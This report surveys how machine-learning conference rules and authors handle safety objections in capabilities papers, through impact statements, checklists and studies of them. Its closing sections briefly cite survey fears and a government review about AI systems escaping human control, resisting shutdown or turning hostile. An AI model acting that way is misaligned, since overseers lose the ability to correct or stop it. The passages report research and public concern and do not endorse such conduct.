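# How capabilities research papers handle safety objections in their own text

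## Where papers answer safety objections and what conferences require

Machine-learning papers sometimes include a passage on how the work could cause harm and why its authors published it anyway. One of the best known is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Its authors wrote that better text generation would help people who produce spam and disinformation as well as people with honest uses for it, and that they were focusing on the harms to encourage work on reducing them. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) gathered the impact statements (passages on the work's possible effects on society) from all 1,898 papers at the NeurIPS 2020 conference. The GPT-3 paper had the longest, at 4,337 words.

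Most such passages are far shorter, and many exist because a conference required them. Conference organisers decide whether authors must discuss harm, where the discussion goes, whether it takes space away from the results, and what reviewers should do with it. Readers need to know these rules to judge what the passages show about researchers' views. A sentence that an author had to write, in a section that took no space from the results, is weaker evidence of concern than one she volunteered in her introduction.

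### Capabilities research and safety objections

Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Examples include a new model architecture and a faster way to train an existing one. A safety objection is a reason to think that a piece of research raises the risk of harm, through misuse, accident, unfair treatment or loss of human control. Reviewers and outside critics raise some of these objections, but in the papers themselves the authors usually supply both the objection and the reply, often in the same paragraph, so they choose which objections to address.

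The line between capabilities research and safety research is disputed, and the dispute is largely about whether to classify papers by purpose or by effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers people prefer, is the standard example of a method that is hard to classify. It came largely out of research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and it also helped turn language models into mass-market products. The early work can be called safety research because of its purpose, but someone who classifies by effect may call it capabilities research because it made the systems more useful and so sped up investment in them.

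Sorting by purpose is easier because authors can state their purpose, while nobody can list every effect of a general method in advance. Its weakness is that a good purpose is easy to claim. Sorting by effect avoids that problem, but almost any successful safety technique also makes a system easier to sell. Official guidance blurs the line as well. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the main conferences on language technology, gives authors a list of possible mitigations, meaning steps that reduce a named harm. The list includes "improving the efficiency and accessibility of NLP" (natural language processing), although making AI cheaper and more widely available is a capabilities goal under the definition above.

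Neither NeurIPS nor ICML has a submission category called capabilities research. In 2020 NeurIPS listed AI safety as a topic under "Social Aspects of ML", and ICML now places safety under "trustworthy machine learning", next to fairness and privacy. The conferences' rules on discussing harm apply to a theorem about optimisation as much as to a new language model. The figures researchers have gathered under those rules therefore mostly show how machine-learning researchers in general write about harm, and are only indirect evidence about capabilities papers.

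A safety objection also differs from a technical limitation, which is a way in which a method works less well, or less widely, than a reader might assume. The ACL Rolling Review checklist lists the two separately. Under limitations, authors should state their assumptions and how narrow their tests were. The checklist's example is a speech recogniser that fails on technical jargon and so cannot reliably caption lectures. Under risks, authors should consider disinformation, surveillance, the environmental cost of training, unfairness, privacy and security. A useful test is to imagine that the method works perfectly. The limitation would then disappear, but the safety objection would often become stronger, because a generator of fake profiles does more harm when the profiles are convincing.

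Limitations and safety objections overlap when a model's failure could hurt someone. If a medical classifier performs poorly on one group of patients, that is both a limitation and a safety objection. Under the same guidance, authors cover this case by separately considering harms from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. Authors can still blur the distinction to their advantage. A paragraph admitting that a model sometimes makes mistakes may look like a discussion of risk, even if it doesn't address what people could do with the model when it works correctly.

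### How peer review works, and where a reply can appear

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three large general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers who work on language also submit to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

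The process is similar at all of them. Authors upload an anonymous paper by a fixed deadline, and reviewers, many of whom also have papers under review, judge it. ICML aims for three reviews of each paper. The authors respond, the reviewers discuss, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. ACL splits the process into two stages. Reviewers in the shared pool at ACL Rolling Review first assess the paper, and the authors then take the reviews to a particular conference, whose program chairs decide whether to accept the paper.

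Reviewers can also flag a paper for an ethical problem. At NeurIPS and ICML, a flagged paper gets a second review from ethics reviewers chosen by the organisers. These reviewers can comment on the paper but cannot reject it. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run that year's conference, can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

Two features of this system limit what any rule about harm can achieve. First, all four venues let authors post a paper publicly before or during review, so people may already have read a paper that a conference rejects. Second, ICML and ICLR do not require reviewers to read appendices, so a discussion of misuse in an appendix may go unread during review.

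Authors can answer a safety objection in several places, some more likely to be read than others. The answer can appear in the introduction, discussion or conclusion, in a limitations section after the main text, or in a dedicated section after that. NeurIPS called this dedicated section a broader-impact statement, ICML calls it an impact statement, ICLR an ethics statement and ACL "ethical considerations". ICML waives the impact statement for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new technical results, but requires them to include a section that answers opposing views. Authors can also respond to objections during peer review. ICLR posts reviews publicly while discussion is still under way, and ICML and NeurIPS publish them for accepted papers, so a reviewer's objection and the authors' answer can remain public even if the final paper mentions neither. When a laboratory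 releases a model, it may also reply in a system card, a document on the model's safety tests and risks that no conference reviews.

The checklist, the least familiar of these places, is a form of yes, no or not-applicable questions on research practice that authors submit with a paper. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to assess whether research is reproducible, includes a typical entry. The authors answered yes when asked whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts on society. They explained that such a tool could support overburdened human reviewers, and that they also discuss what it means for "the social contract of peer-review". The entry only directs the reader to an argument elsewhere in the paper.

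### From a proposal to a requirement, 2018 to 2020

The idea behind the current rules dates from 2018, when members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, published a proposal online. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues reissued it as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (2021). They observed that computer scientists routinely claim social benefits for their work and almost never mention social costs, like doctors who write about a treatment and leave out its side effects. They proposed that reviewers use their existing power to insist that papers and grant proposals consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and support the discussion with citations. As a first threshold for "reasonable", they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

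They also proposed that authors whose work does more harm than good should first describe policies or technologies that could make the benefits outweigh the harms. If authors could not make that case, reviewers of grant proposals should be very critical, because the public should not pay for research that hurts it. Conferences should still publish such papers, but a researcher's record of choosing harmful projects should count against them in hiring and promotion. The proposal was therefore meant from the start to make researchers disclose harms, without having reviewers reject papers over them.

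Hecht and colleagues expected the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that authors already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that many harms, such as job losses from self-driving vehicles, were foreseeable years ahead. The point about consistency is sound, but authors could also be consistent by leaving out speculative benefits, and a proof about convergence rates may well be better off without a discussion of either benefits or harms. Hecht and colleagues also predicted that some authors would write boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

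In its *Call For Papers* (2020), NeurIPS became the first large machine-learning conference to require every author to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work". The statement had to cover ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad, and did not count toward the eight-page limit.

The organisers were less clear about the consequences of a bad statement or a harmful paper. In the same call they warned that a submission "may be rejected for ethical considerations", whatever its scientific quality, and gave as examples work that reinforces unfair bias or has harm as its primary purpose. Yet in its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said a paper could not be rejected solely because of its broader-impact section. Reviewers would check whether authors had addressed the subject adequately, but the organisers named no consequence for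 failing to do so. Michael Littman described a stricter process in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), in which ordinary reviewers would judge technical merit alone and a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from a second group with expertise in ethics.

These statements can be reconciled, because a paper could fail for what the research was or did but not for how its authors wrote about it. But an author had to read three documents together to work that out, and the distinction removed most of the incentive to write well. An author with a dangerous result gained nothing by describing the danger fully, and might get the paper flagged for doing so. The word "required" was also weaker than it looked, because NeurIPS let authors whose work was very theoretical or general write that the discussion was not applicable,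 and supplied the wording.

### The checklist of 2021 and its descendants

The requirement for a separate statement lasted one year. In a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the next program chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to write about it. The chairs had drawn on a survey of authors, a workshop on the 2020 experiment and similar efforts elsewhere. Their checklist covered reproducibility, transparency and research ethics, and its only question on social harm was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts of their work. All authors had to fill in the checklist, but they could answer no, and the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about harms.

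The change that probably mattered most to authors was that, from 2021, a paragraph on misuse counted toward the page limit and so competed with experiments and proofs for space. In 2020 it had been exempt. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to give priority to social impacts in the added space, but they could not enforce this, and authors short of room had an obvious reason to use the extra page for results. The chairs did clear up the confusion over rejection. Ethics reviewers could only comment, and only program chairs could reject a paper on ethical grounds, in extreme cases.

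NeurIPS still follows this model. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) makes the checklist mandatory and leaves it out of the page count. Authors do not need a section called "broader impacts", but they should still consider negative impacts, and any discussion must fit within the page limit. The checklist question has widened since 2021, and authors now state whether they discuss positive as well as negative impacts, as the copy in *ARA* shows. According to the template instructions reproduced in *Paper information checklist*, the organisers reject a paper without a checklist before review, but an honest "no" to a checklist question is usually harmless.

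NeurIPS also has a code of ethics, which makes more concrete demands than its checklist. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors whose work could open security holes or cause serious accidents should recommend or build protections, and those who release models with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards. The code's areas of concern include safety, security, surveillance, deception, the environment and human rights. It does not list loss of human control over AI systems separately, although an author could raise it under side effects or accidents. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) quotes the 2018 proposal's warning that researchers can no longer simply assume a net positive impact.

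The ACL conferences adapted the NeurIPS checklist almost at once. The program chairs of NAACL 2022, the association's North American conference, developed the Responsible NLP Research checklist with the editors of ACL Rolling Review, the association's reviewing service. The service acknowledges that the checklist draws largely on three earlier ones: the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, one on responsible data use and one on reproducibility in language research. Authors answer whether they described the limitations of their work and, separately, whether they discussed its potential risks. They must point to the relevant section if they answer yes and give a justification if they answer no. Editors can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically leave out both. Under the guidance, approval from an institutional ethics board does not excuse authors from discussing the work's impact on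 society.

ACL treats limitations more strictly than harms. Since December 2023 it has required a section titled "Limitations", and ACL Rolling Review rejects papers that lack one without sending them to reviewers. A section on ethical considerations is optional. Neither section counts toward the page limit. An author who omits the ethics section must still answer the checklist question on risks, but can point to a few sentences elsewhere. Unlike its counterparts, ACL reserves the right to reject papers whose authors "have inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns". NeurIPS, by contrast, told authors in 2020 that it would not reject any paper solely because of its broader-impact section.

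### ICML brings back the statement, and ICLR leaves it optional

ICML based its 2023 paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist and asked authors whether they had discussed negative impacts such as disinformation, privacy violations or unfairness. Reviewers were to treat the guidelines as one factor in their judgement. ICML repeated the text in 2024, when papers at the conference also carried impact statements.

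ICML's 2026 call for papers requires a separate section on the work's "potential broader impact", including its ethical aspects and possible future consequences for society. The section goes at the end of the paper and doesn't count toward the page limit. The requirement repeats, nearly word for word, a sentence that NeurIPS used in 2020 and dropped a year later, and ICML directs authors to a guide written for the NeurIPS requirement. ICML also offers a ready-made sentence for work whose consequences are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning, but warns that the sentence will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper.

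ICML's separate *Research Ethics* document covers what authors should do beyond that sentence. The organisers expect a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated with the proposed methods", the application or the data, and they strongly encourage authors to propose mitigations. Authors need not comprehensively address risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in unforeseeable or speculative ways. This exception is sensible for a paper on matrix factorisation but harder to defend for capabilities research, which often aims for generality. The more widely useful a method is, the more of its possible harms its authors can describe as speculative, so the duty to discuss them is lightest for some of the papers with the broadest effects.

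ICLR asks for the least. In its 2026 guide, it recommends an ethics statement to authors who feel that their paper raises questions under the conference's code of ethics, and it lists "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications" among the suitable topics. The statement may run to one page and does not count toward the page limit. Authors who know of no ethical issue can leave it out, though everyone must read the code and acknowledge it when submitting. ICLR kept this wording for 2027, so the ethics statement is still optional, but it made a separate statement on how the authors used AI tools compulsory.

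Because ICLR's ethics statement is optional, including one usually means somebody thought there was something to discuss. A missing statement is harder to interpret, since the authors may have considered the harms and found none worth mentioning, or may never have considered them. ICML requires a statement in every paper, but authors can use the ready-made sentence, so many of these statements are as uninformative as a missing one at ICLR.

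The table sets out the wording from the first requirement to the most recent.

| Venue | Year | What authors must or may provide | Mandatory? | Counts toward page limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2020 | Broader-impact statement, positive and negative | Yes, but "not applicable" allowed | No |
| NeurIPS | 2021 | Checklist | Yes | No |
| NeurIPS | 2021 | Discussion of negative impacts, anywhere in the paper | No separate section required | Yes |
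| NeurIPS | 2026 | Checklist | Yes | No |
| NeurIPS | 2026 | Discussion of impacts, anywhere in the paper | No separate section required | Yes |
| ICML | 2026 | Impact statement | Yes, but a ready-made sentence is allowed | No |
| ACL Rolling Review | 2026 | Limitations section | Yes | No |
| ACL Rolling Review | 2026 | Ethical considerations section | No | No |
| ACL Rolling Review | 2026 | Checklist with a question on risks | Yes | No, it is part of the submission form |
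| ICLR | 2026 and 2027 | Ethics statement of up to one page | No | No |

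## What content analyses of impact statements have found

Conference rules have led authors to write thousands of short passages on harm. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have studied these passages using content analysis, which means assigning passages to defined categories and counting how many fall into each. The results show how much authors wrote and which dangers they chose to name.

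### How a content analysis works

Researchers first choose which texts to read, either every paper from a conference or a sample. If authors can put the impact statement anywhere in a paper, the researchers also need a reliable way to find it. They then write a codebook, a list of categories (codes) with definitions, and assign one or more codes to each passage. In deductive coding, they fix the codes in advance, often borrowing them from earlier work. In inductive coding, they build the codes from the texts, which suits a new kind of document because nobody yet knows what authors will write. They usually add codes until further reading turns up nothing new, a point called saturation.

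Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, combined the two approaches on 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP, two conferences on language technology. They started with 25 codes and added 25 more. Of the new codes, 22 came from papers published from 2020 to 2022 and three from the next three years, a pattern roughly consistent with saturation. However, a language model did most of this coding. In a test, when human readers thought an idea needed a new code, the model put it under an existing one about a third of the time, so a danger that few authors mention can be lost in a broad category.

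Two people may also read the same passage differently. Researchers therefore have at least two coders label some texts independently and then measure how often they agree. Simple agreement flatters the coders when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each attach a code to a tenth of the statements at random. They will agree on 82% of statements by luck, mostly because both leave the code off. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

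κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders in this example agreed on 90% of statements, their kappa would be only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of coders. The human coders in Thaeprasit and colleagues' study reached an alpha of 0.644, slightly below the 0.667 that Klaus Krippendorff considered the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Authors' admissions are hard to sort even with written definitions, so two studies may differ by a few percentage points because of their coders rather than the papers they coded.

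### The four NeurIPS studies

The earliest study, *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), appeared just before the 2020 conference. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read 35 accepted papers that were already online as preprints and grouped quotations from the impact statements under concerning and encouraging trends. These trends are good evidence that some authors reasoned in a certain way, but without counts they don't show how many did. Some authors may also have revised their statements before final publication.

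Ashurst and colleagues matched each of the 1,898 impact statements from 2020 with its paper's subject area and its authors' institutions, and measured length and word frequency by computer. They closely read only the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer, to identify opt-outs, which say only that an impact discussion does not apply.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) coded 300 of the same statements by hand. They recorded which areas of impact authors raised, how specific and certain the authors were, and what mitigations they recommended. A human reader can recognise a privacy problem even if the author never uses the word "privacy", whereas a word count would miss it. But coding by hand means a smaller sample and more dependence on the coders' judgement.

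*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) examines statements from 2021, which were harder to find because NeurIPS no longer asked for a separate section. The team wrote a program that searched each paper and its appendix for five phrases, such as "broader impact" and "negative impact", and extracted the text from there to the next heading. It found statements in 768 papers. The team read 340 statements together to develop their categories, then coded a random 231. They say they settled on themes through discussion but report no agreement statistic.

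Liu and colleagues also checked for missed statements by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers in which the program had found none. None of the 12 discussed social impact. This is only weak evidence that the program missed little, because the result is statistically compatible with as many as 22% of the 1,566 papers, or about 340, discussing it. The program most likely missed papers that mention misuse in an introduction or discussion section without using any of the five phrases. A capabilities paper with such a passage would be counted as having no statement.

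### How much authors wrote

The average NeurIPS 2020 statement had 169 words in about seven sentences. The median was 138 words, lower than the mean because a few statements were very long. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest was the GPT-3 paper's. The example in NeurIPS's guidance had 191 words, so many authors may have written as much as they thought the organisers expected. Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey in which just under half of responding authors had spent less than an hour on the statement.

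About 10% of authors (185) opted out. The figure depends somewhat on judgement, because 74 of the short statements were ambiguous. Some authors wrote that no discussion was applicable but then mentioned a real-world use, and others acknowledged that their method "brings risk" without naming any. Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the 74 as opt-outs. The rate would have been 7% if they had counted none of them and 11% if they had counted them all.

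The differences between subjects were much larger than this uncertainty. A quarter of authors working on theory and 24% of those working on optimisation opted out of writing a statement, against 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Average length followed the same pattern, rising from 117 words in theory to 211 in social aspects. Three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement even though NeurIPS had excused them.

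Impact statements averaged 340 words in natural language processing papers and 166 in computer vision papers. Excluding the GPT-3 paper, which inflates the first figure, the language average is still 223. The shorter vision statements may be surprising, since computer vision supplies the technology for face recognition and much surveillance. Employer made less difference. The opt-out rate was 11% for papers with only academic authors and 7% for papers with only industry authors, though the second figure represents only eight papers.

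Length is a poor guide to quality. A 60-word statement can name a specific danger and a remedy, while a 300-word statement can discuss only the benefits of faster training. The 2021 statements that Liu and colleagues found in the main text had a median of 113 words, but their writers had to fit them within the page limit, so the drop in length from 2020 does not show that they cared less.

### Which dangers authors named

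In the hand-coded sample from 2020, bias came up in 24% of statements, robustness (whether a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions) in 21.3% and privacy in 19.3%. The environment followed at 10%, labour at 6.3% and media and misinformation at 6%. With 300 statements, a share near 20% has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but the gap between bias and labour is too large to be chance.

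These percentages probably overstate how many authors named each item as a danger. Nanayakkara and colleagues coded good effects as well as bad ones, and authors can raise any of these subjects as a benefit. For example, a paper may mention energy use because its method makes training more efficient, or robustness because its method helps models resist attacks.

Ashurst and colleagues' word counts for all 1,898 statements point to the same subjects. "Privacy" occurs 403 times, "bias" and "biases" 641 times together, "fairness" 243 times, "malicious" 113 times, and "surveillance" 79 times. These counts are flawed because they include denials, such as a statement that a method poses no threat to privacy. Ashurst and colleagues also found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 synonyms of "negative" per statement. They called this comparison a "crude proxy" because an author may mention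 a use in healthcare as a benefit without using any positive word.

The 2021 statements covered much the same topics. Liu and colleagues found repeated concerns about misuse for deepfakes, fake news and intrusive surveillance. The examples varied widely in severity and included, in at least one paper, the possibility of helping someone develop biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues thought that the focus on malicious users narrowed the discussion, since well-intentioned users can also cause harm and the remedies differ. For example, restricting access to code may stop a criminal, but a hospital that trusts a model too much needs better information about where it fails.

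Boyarskaya and colleagues found a different kind of narrowness in 2020. Some authors considered only harm in war, in government or in a mass disaster, and so had little trouble declaring their work harmless. One group wrote, in a passage the paper quotes, that their work "does not pose foreseeable risks regarding defense, security, and other sensitive fields", but did not mention smaller harms to individuals. Boyarskaya and colleagues also found authors who did better, including some who pointed out that their method could cost crowdworkers the income they earn by labelling data.

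### Ethics statements in language and music research

Later researchers turned to specialised fields. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) searched 8,048 articles on language technology from 2022 and 2023 and extracted 1,580 ethics statements. Two authors coded the statements, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.77. The most common concerns were bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact. Misinformation became more common in the second year, which the researchers tentatively link to the wider availability of language models.

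More than a third of the papers named no concern. Most statements contained disclaimers, such as that the authors had paid their annotators fairly or had followed the ACL code of ethics. An ethics statement in this field covers the conduct of the research as well as its consequences, so authors can write one without considering how the result might be used. The opt-out rate at NeurIPS in 2020 is therefore not directly comparable.

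Karamolegkou and colleagues also tested whether four language models could find the concerns automatically. The models did reasonably well but tended to list too many concerns and often ignored negation. Given a statement whose authors foresaw no significant harm and said that their work protected privacy, three of the four listed privacy or personal data as a concern. Like simple word counts, some more sophisticated tools therefore overstate how many dangers authors acknowledge.

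AI music is a small research field, but some of its papers come closer than most to capabilities research. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 prominent papers on music generation from the previous five years, most of them from large technology companies and established academic groups. Thirteen had an ethics statement, with a median length of 147 words. Seven of these discussed the effect on musicians' work and income, and six discussed bias. None of the 25 mentioned the environment, although training large models uses a lot of electricity.

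Barnett and colleagues compared these papers with the 2024 proceedings of ISMIR, the main conference on music information retrieval, which offers authors an optional extra page for ethics. Of the 133 papers, 37 included this page. Six of the 37 statements contained only a note that an institutional board had approved the project, and two more did not engage with ethical effects, which left 29 with some discussion of harm. The most common subject was copyright infringement, which appeared in 13 of them.

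Only two of the thirteen statements in the prominent papers fell under copyright. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of even acknowledging possible infringement, and 20 of the 25 papers had at least one industry author. The low count also depends partly on the coding. Six other statements were placed in a separate category, the legal acquisition of data, because they asserted that the training music had been obtained lawfully. Eight of the thirteen therefore touched on the music's legal status, but most did so to defend the work. Moûsai, which presents a music generator trained on about 50,000 songs scraped from Spotify, is one of the two papers counted under copyright, and it too argued that its use of the music was exempt.

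The table compares the music figures with the hand-coded NeurIPS sample. The ISMIR column leaves out the eight statements that don't discuss harm, which raises its percentages somewhat. With 13 or 29 statements, a single paper shifts a figure by several points.

| Subject | NeurIPS 2020 (300 statements) | ISMIR 2024 (29 statements) | Prominent AI music papers (13 statements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in general | 24% | 24% | 46% |
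| Privacy | 19.3% | 10% | Not listed |
| Environment | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Labour | 6.3% | 28% | 54% |
| Copyright | Not listed | 45% | 15% |

Labour shows the sharpest difference. Someone building a music generator can see whose jobs it might affect, while someone developing a general learning algorithm has no particular occupation in mind. The language papers fit this explanation, since only 10 of the 1,580 ethics statements mention unemployment. Authors seem more likely to name a harm when their paper is close to a product, which would also explain why opt-outs at NeurIPS were rare in applications and common in theory. If so, researchers working on general-purpose capabilities may write least about their work's broadest effects.

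### What "safety" meant, and whether loss of control appears

"Safety" occurs 202 times in the NeurIPS 2020 statements, so it appears in at most 11% of them, and in fewer if some statements repeat it. Ashurst and colleagues list safety among the established themes, but they did not sort the uses by meaning, and the word has several meanings in machine learning.

"Safety" can refer to the physical safety of people near a self-driving car or a robot. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it can mean preventing the system from taking damaging actions while it learns. For a chatbot, it often means avoiding offensive or inappropriate replies, the main subject of a 2021 paper on safety in conversational AI that Karamolegkou and colleagues discuss. It can also mean keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The physical sense was probably common in the 2020 statements,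 where "autonomous" occurs 240 times and "robots" 123 times, but this is a guess based on those word counts. Because the word has several senses, the figure of 202 can't be used to measure concern about advanced AI.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review commissioned by governments, covers hypothesised outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The report adds that the consequences need not be catastrophic, and that researchers had described the routes to catastrophe only in broad terms.

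None of the four NeurIPS studies reports how many statements raise this danger. The nearest example is in the 2021 sample, where one paper discussed risks from misalignment between humans and AI, in which a system pursues something other than what people want. It proposed using data on human preferences to adjust and filter trained agents before deployment. Liu and colleagues quote the passage as an example of a mitigation that authors leave to the future, and do not say whether other papers in the sample raised the same risk.

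Loss of control was a rare worry in impact statements from 2020 and 2021, though nobody has measured how rare. If it had been as common as bias or privacy, coders reading hundreds of statements by hand would very likely have given it a category. The lack of a count does not prove that authors never raised it, since coders create categories for what they see often and could have put a few remarks about uncontrollable systems under "safety" or "robustness".

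The closest thing to a direct comparison is a survey that Karamolegkou and colleagues ran alongside their collection of ethics statements. They asked 200 people, including professionals in the field and ordinary users, to describe any ethical concerns they had about language technology. Many respondents feared losing control or supervision of the models. One asked whether people might become unable to shut language models down, and another asked what would happen if the models turned hostile to humanity. When the team sorted all the concerns into an existing list of risks from language models, 55 did not clearly fit. These included AI autonomy, AI dominance and lack of supervision, along with less dramatic concerns such as unclear responsibility. About four-fifths of the 55 came only from the survey. Most of the rest came only from the ethics statements, and they did not fit the list mainly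 because the statements left the source of the harm unclear.

Laypeople raised most of the concerns that were new to the collection, while professionals mostly repeated those that authors had already listed. Survey respondents described their worries about a whole technology, whereas authors described the ethics of one paper. An author who fears loss of control may still consider it irrelevant to a paper on translating Finnish, so leaving a danger out of a statement doesn't mean the author overlooked it. Timing also affects the comparison, because many of the statements predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The survey sample was also loosely selected, since the team recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, did not record where they lived, and reached mostly people between 20 and 40.

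The difference between the questions explains less of the gap on unemployment. About a quarter of the non-professional respondents named unemployment, but authors raised it in well under 1% of their statements, even though a paper on automating translation or customer service is fairly directly relevant to it.

### Papers the studies leave out

The NeurIPS studies cover accepted papers. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020, so the 1,898 published statements come from about a fifth of them. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) explain in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that ICLR is the only one of the three large conferences that releases all its submissions. NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree. The missing papers may include some of the most troubling ones. In 2021, ethics reviewers examined 215 rejected NeurIPS papers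 whose reviews never became public, compared with the 50 papers whose ethics reviews Liu and colleagues could read.

Few researchers have counted what NeurIPS authors wrote after 2021, although language models have changed greatly since then. Authors' checklist answers can be more specific than a typical statement from 2020. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a largely theoretical paper on how language models reason, acknowledges that people could misuse more capable reasoning models, as they could other gains in capability. It also warns that someone might cite its mathematical bounds to certify a system as reliable without testing it on the actual task. A quarter of theorists opted out in 2020, but neither the older percentages nor this single example can show whether theorists have changed their habits since.

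None of these researchers separated capabilities papers from the rest, which is the most serious gap for the study of capabilities research. Ashurst and colleagues used the subject areas that authors chose at submission, such as algorithms (27% of papers) and deep learning (17%). Each area includes both new methods for making systems more powerful and work on understanding, testing or securing them. Opt-out rates ranged from 1% to 25% across subject areas, so the overall average could be much higher or lower than the rate for capabilities papers.

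Thaeprasit and colleagues compared limitations sections, rather than impact statements, across 29 areas of language research. Authors in human-centred research mentioned societal and ethical risks 5.8 times as often as one would expect if all areas were alike. In two areas closer to capabilities research, authors were more likely to admit technical weaknesses. Those working on efficiency were 3.5 times as likely as expected to report that their results depended on their training settings, and those working on language modelling were 2.9 times as likely to report problems with reproducibility. This fits the idea that capabilities researchers think of weaknesses in technical terms. But the conferences that published these papers give authors a separate place for ethical considerations, and those who worried about misuse may have written about it there.

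## The claim that a paper does no harm or no new harm

Authors often answer a safety objection by denying that it applies to their paper. Some write that the work is too theoretical or too general for anyone to foresee harm from it. Others accept that research like theirs carries risks, but write that the whole subfield already shares those risks, so one more paper makes no difference. These two claims depend on different assumptions, though an author can make both in a single sentence.

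### The argument that nobody can foresee harm

Authors usually compress this argument into a sentence and leave most of it unstated. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The paper contributes a theorem or a general method, with no particular use in view.
2. Research harms people only when someone applies it.
3. Nobody can tell from a theorem or a general method how people will apply it.
4. The authors therefore cannot foresee any harm, and have none to report.

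In the hand-coded sample of 300 NeurIPS statements from 2020, 27 (9%) claimed that the work would do no harm because it was theoretical. Liu and colleagues found the same claim in 18 of their 231 statements from 2021 (7.8%). One group wrote that "as a theoretical work, we do not anticipate any potential negative societal impacts".

With samples of this size, the difference between 9% and 7.8% could easily be chance. The 2021 figure probably also understates how many authors held the view. Statements were optional that year, so an author who thought theory harmless could write nothing, and Liu and colleagues found statements in only a third of papers. Both figures cover machine-learning papers of every kind, and the share among capabilities papers could be quite different.

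Slightly more authors in the 2020 sample (10%) called their work theoretical but described its consequences anyway. This fits Ashurst and colleagues' finding that most theorists did not opt out. Many theorists evidently did not think that working on theory ruled out consequences.

### The ready-made sentences

Some authors who denied any consequences may have been using wording that the conference supplied. In its 2020 answers to authors, NeurIPS suggested a sentence for theoretical papers without foreseeable impact: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Authors could copy that sentence unchanged, but for papers with a reasonable chance of affecting society, NeurIPS offered an outline in which they had to fill in a positive impact, a negative consequence and what might follow if the system failed.

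NeurIPS also let authors write that the discussion was not applicable. This is a more modest claim than saying the work has no foreseeable consequence, because the author is only asking to skip the discussion, not predicting the work's effects. Some authors who wrote that their work had no foreseeable consequence probably only wanted the exemption, but a reader can't tell from the text which they meant.

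The model sentence in ICML's 2026 call for papers is almost the reverse of the NeurIPS one. Authors who use it write that they aim to advance machine learning and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML allows this when the consequences are "well established" and come with any advance in the field. The sentence is therefore closer to the inherited-risk argument, applied to all of machine learning rather than to a subfield.

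In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Jessica Hullman wrote that she found ICML's sentence slightly amusing. It sounded to her like what authors would think without any requirement: that their work matters enormously to society, but they have unfortunately run out of space to explain how.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the papers that use the sentence, so any statement about how many ICML authors rely on it is a guess. A count would be fairly easy to produce, because ICML's accepted papers are public and the wording is fixed enough for a program to search for it. The search would have to allow for small variations, since the version Hullman quoted in 2024 reads "none which we feel" and the 2026 version reads "none of which we feel".

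As an alternative, Hullman also proposed that authors discuss impacts in their related-work section by citing people who have already studied the ethical and social effects of similar technology. Authors who cannot foresee a harm themselves might then find that someone else has identified it. A reader replied under her post that authors would copy the same few citations from paper to paper, and that truly new research may have no critical literature to cite. Hullman was less pessimistic, and assumed that authors whose work posed minimal risk could still decline to discuss impacts. The reader's worry seems most serious for general methods, because there is much less critical writing on algorithms for training neural networks than on face recognition.

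### Theory, generality and foresight

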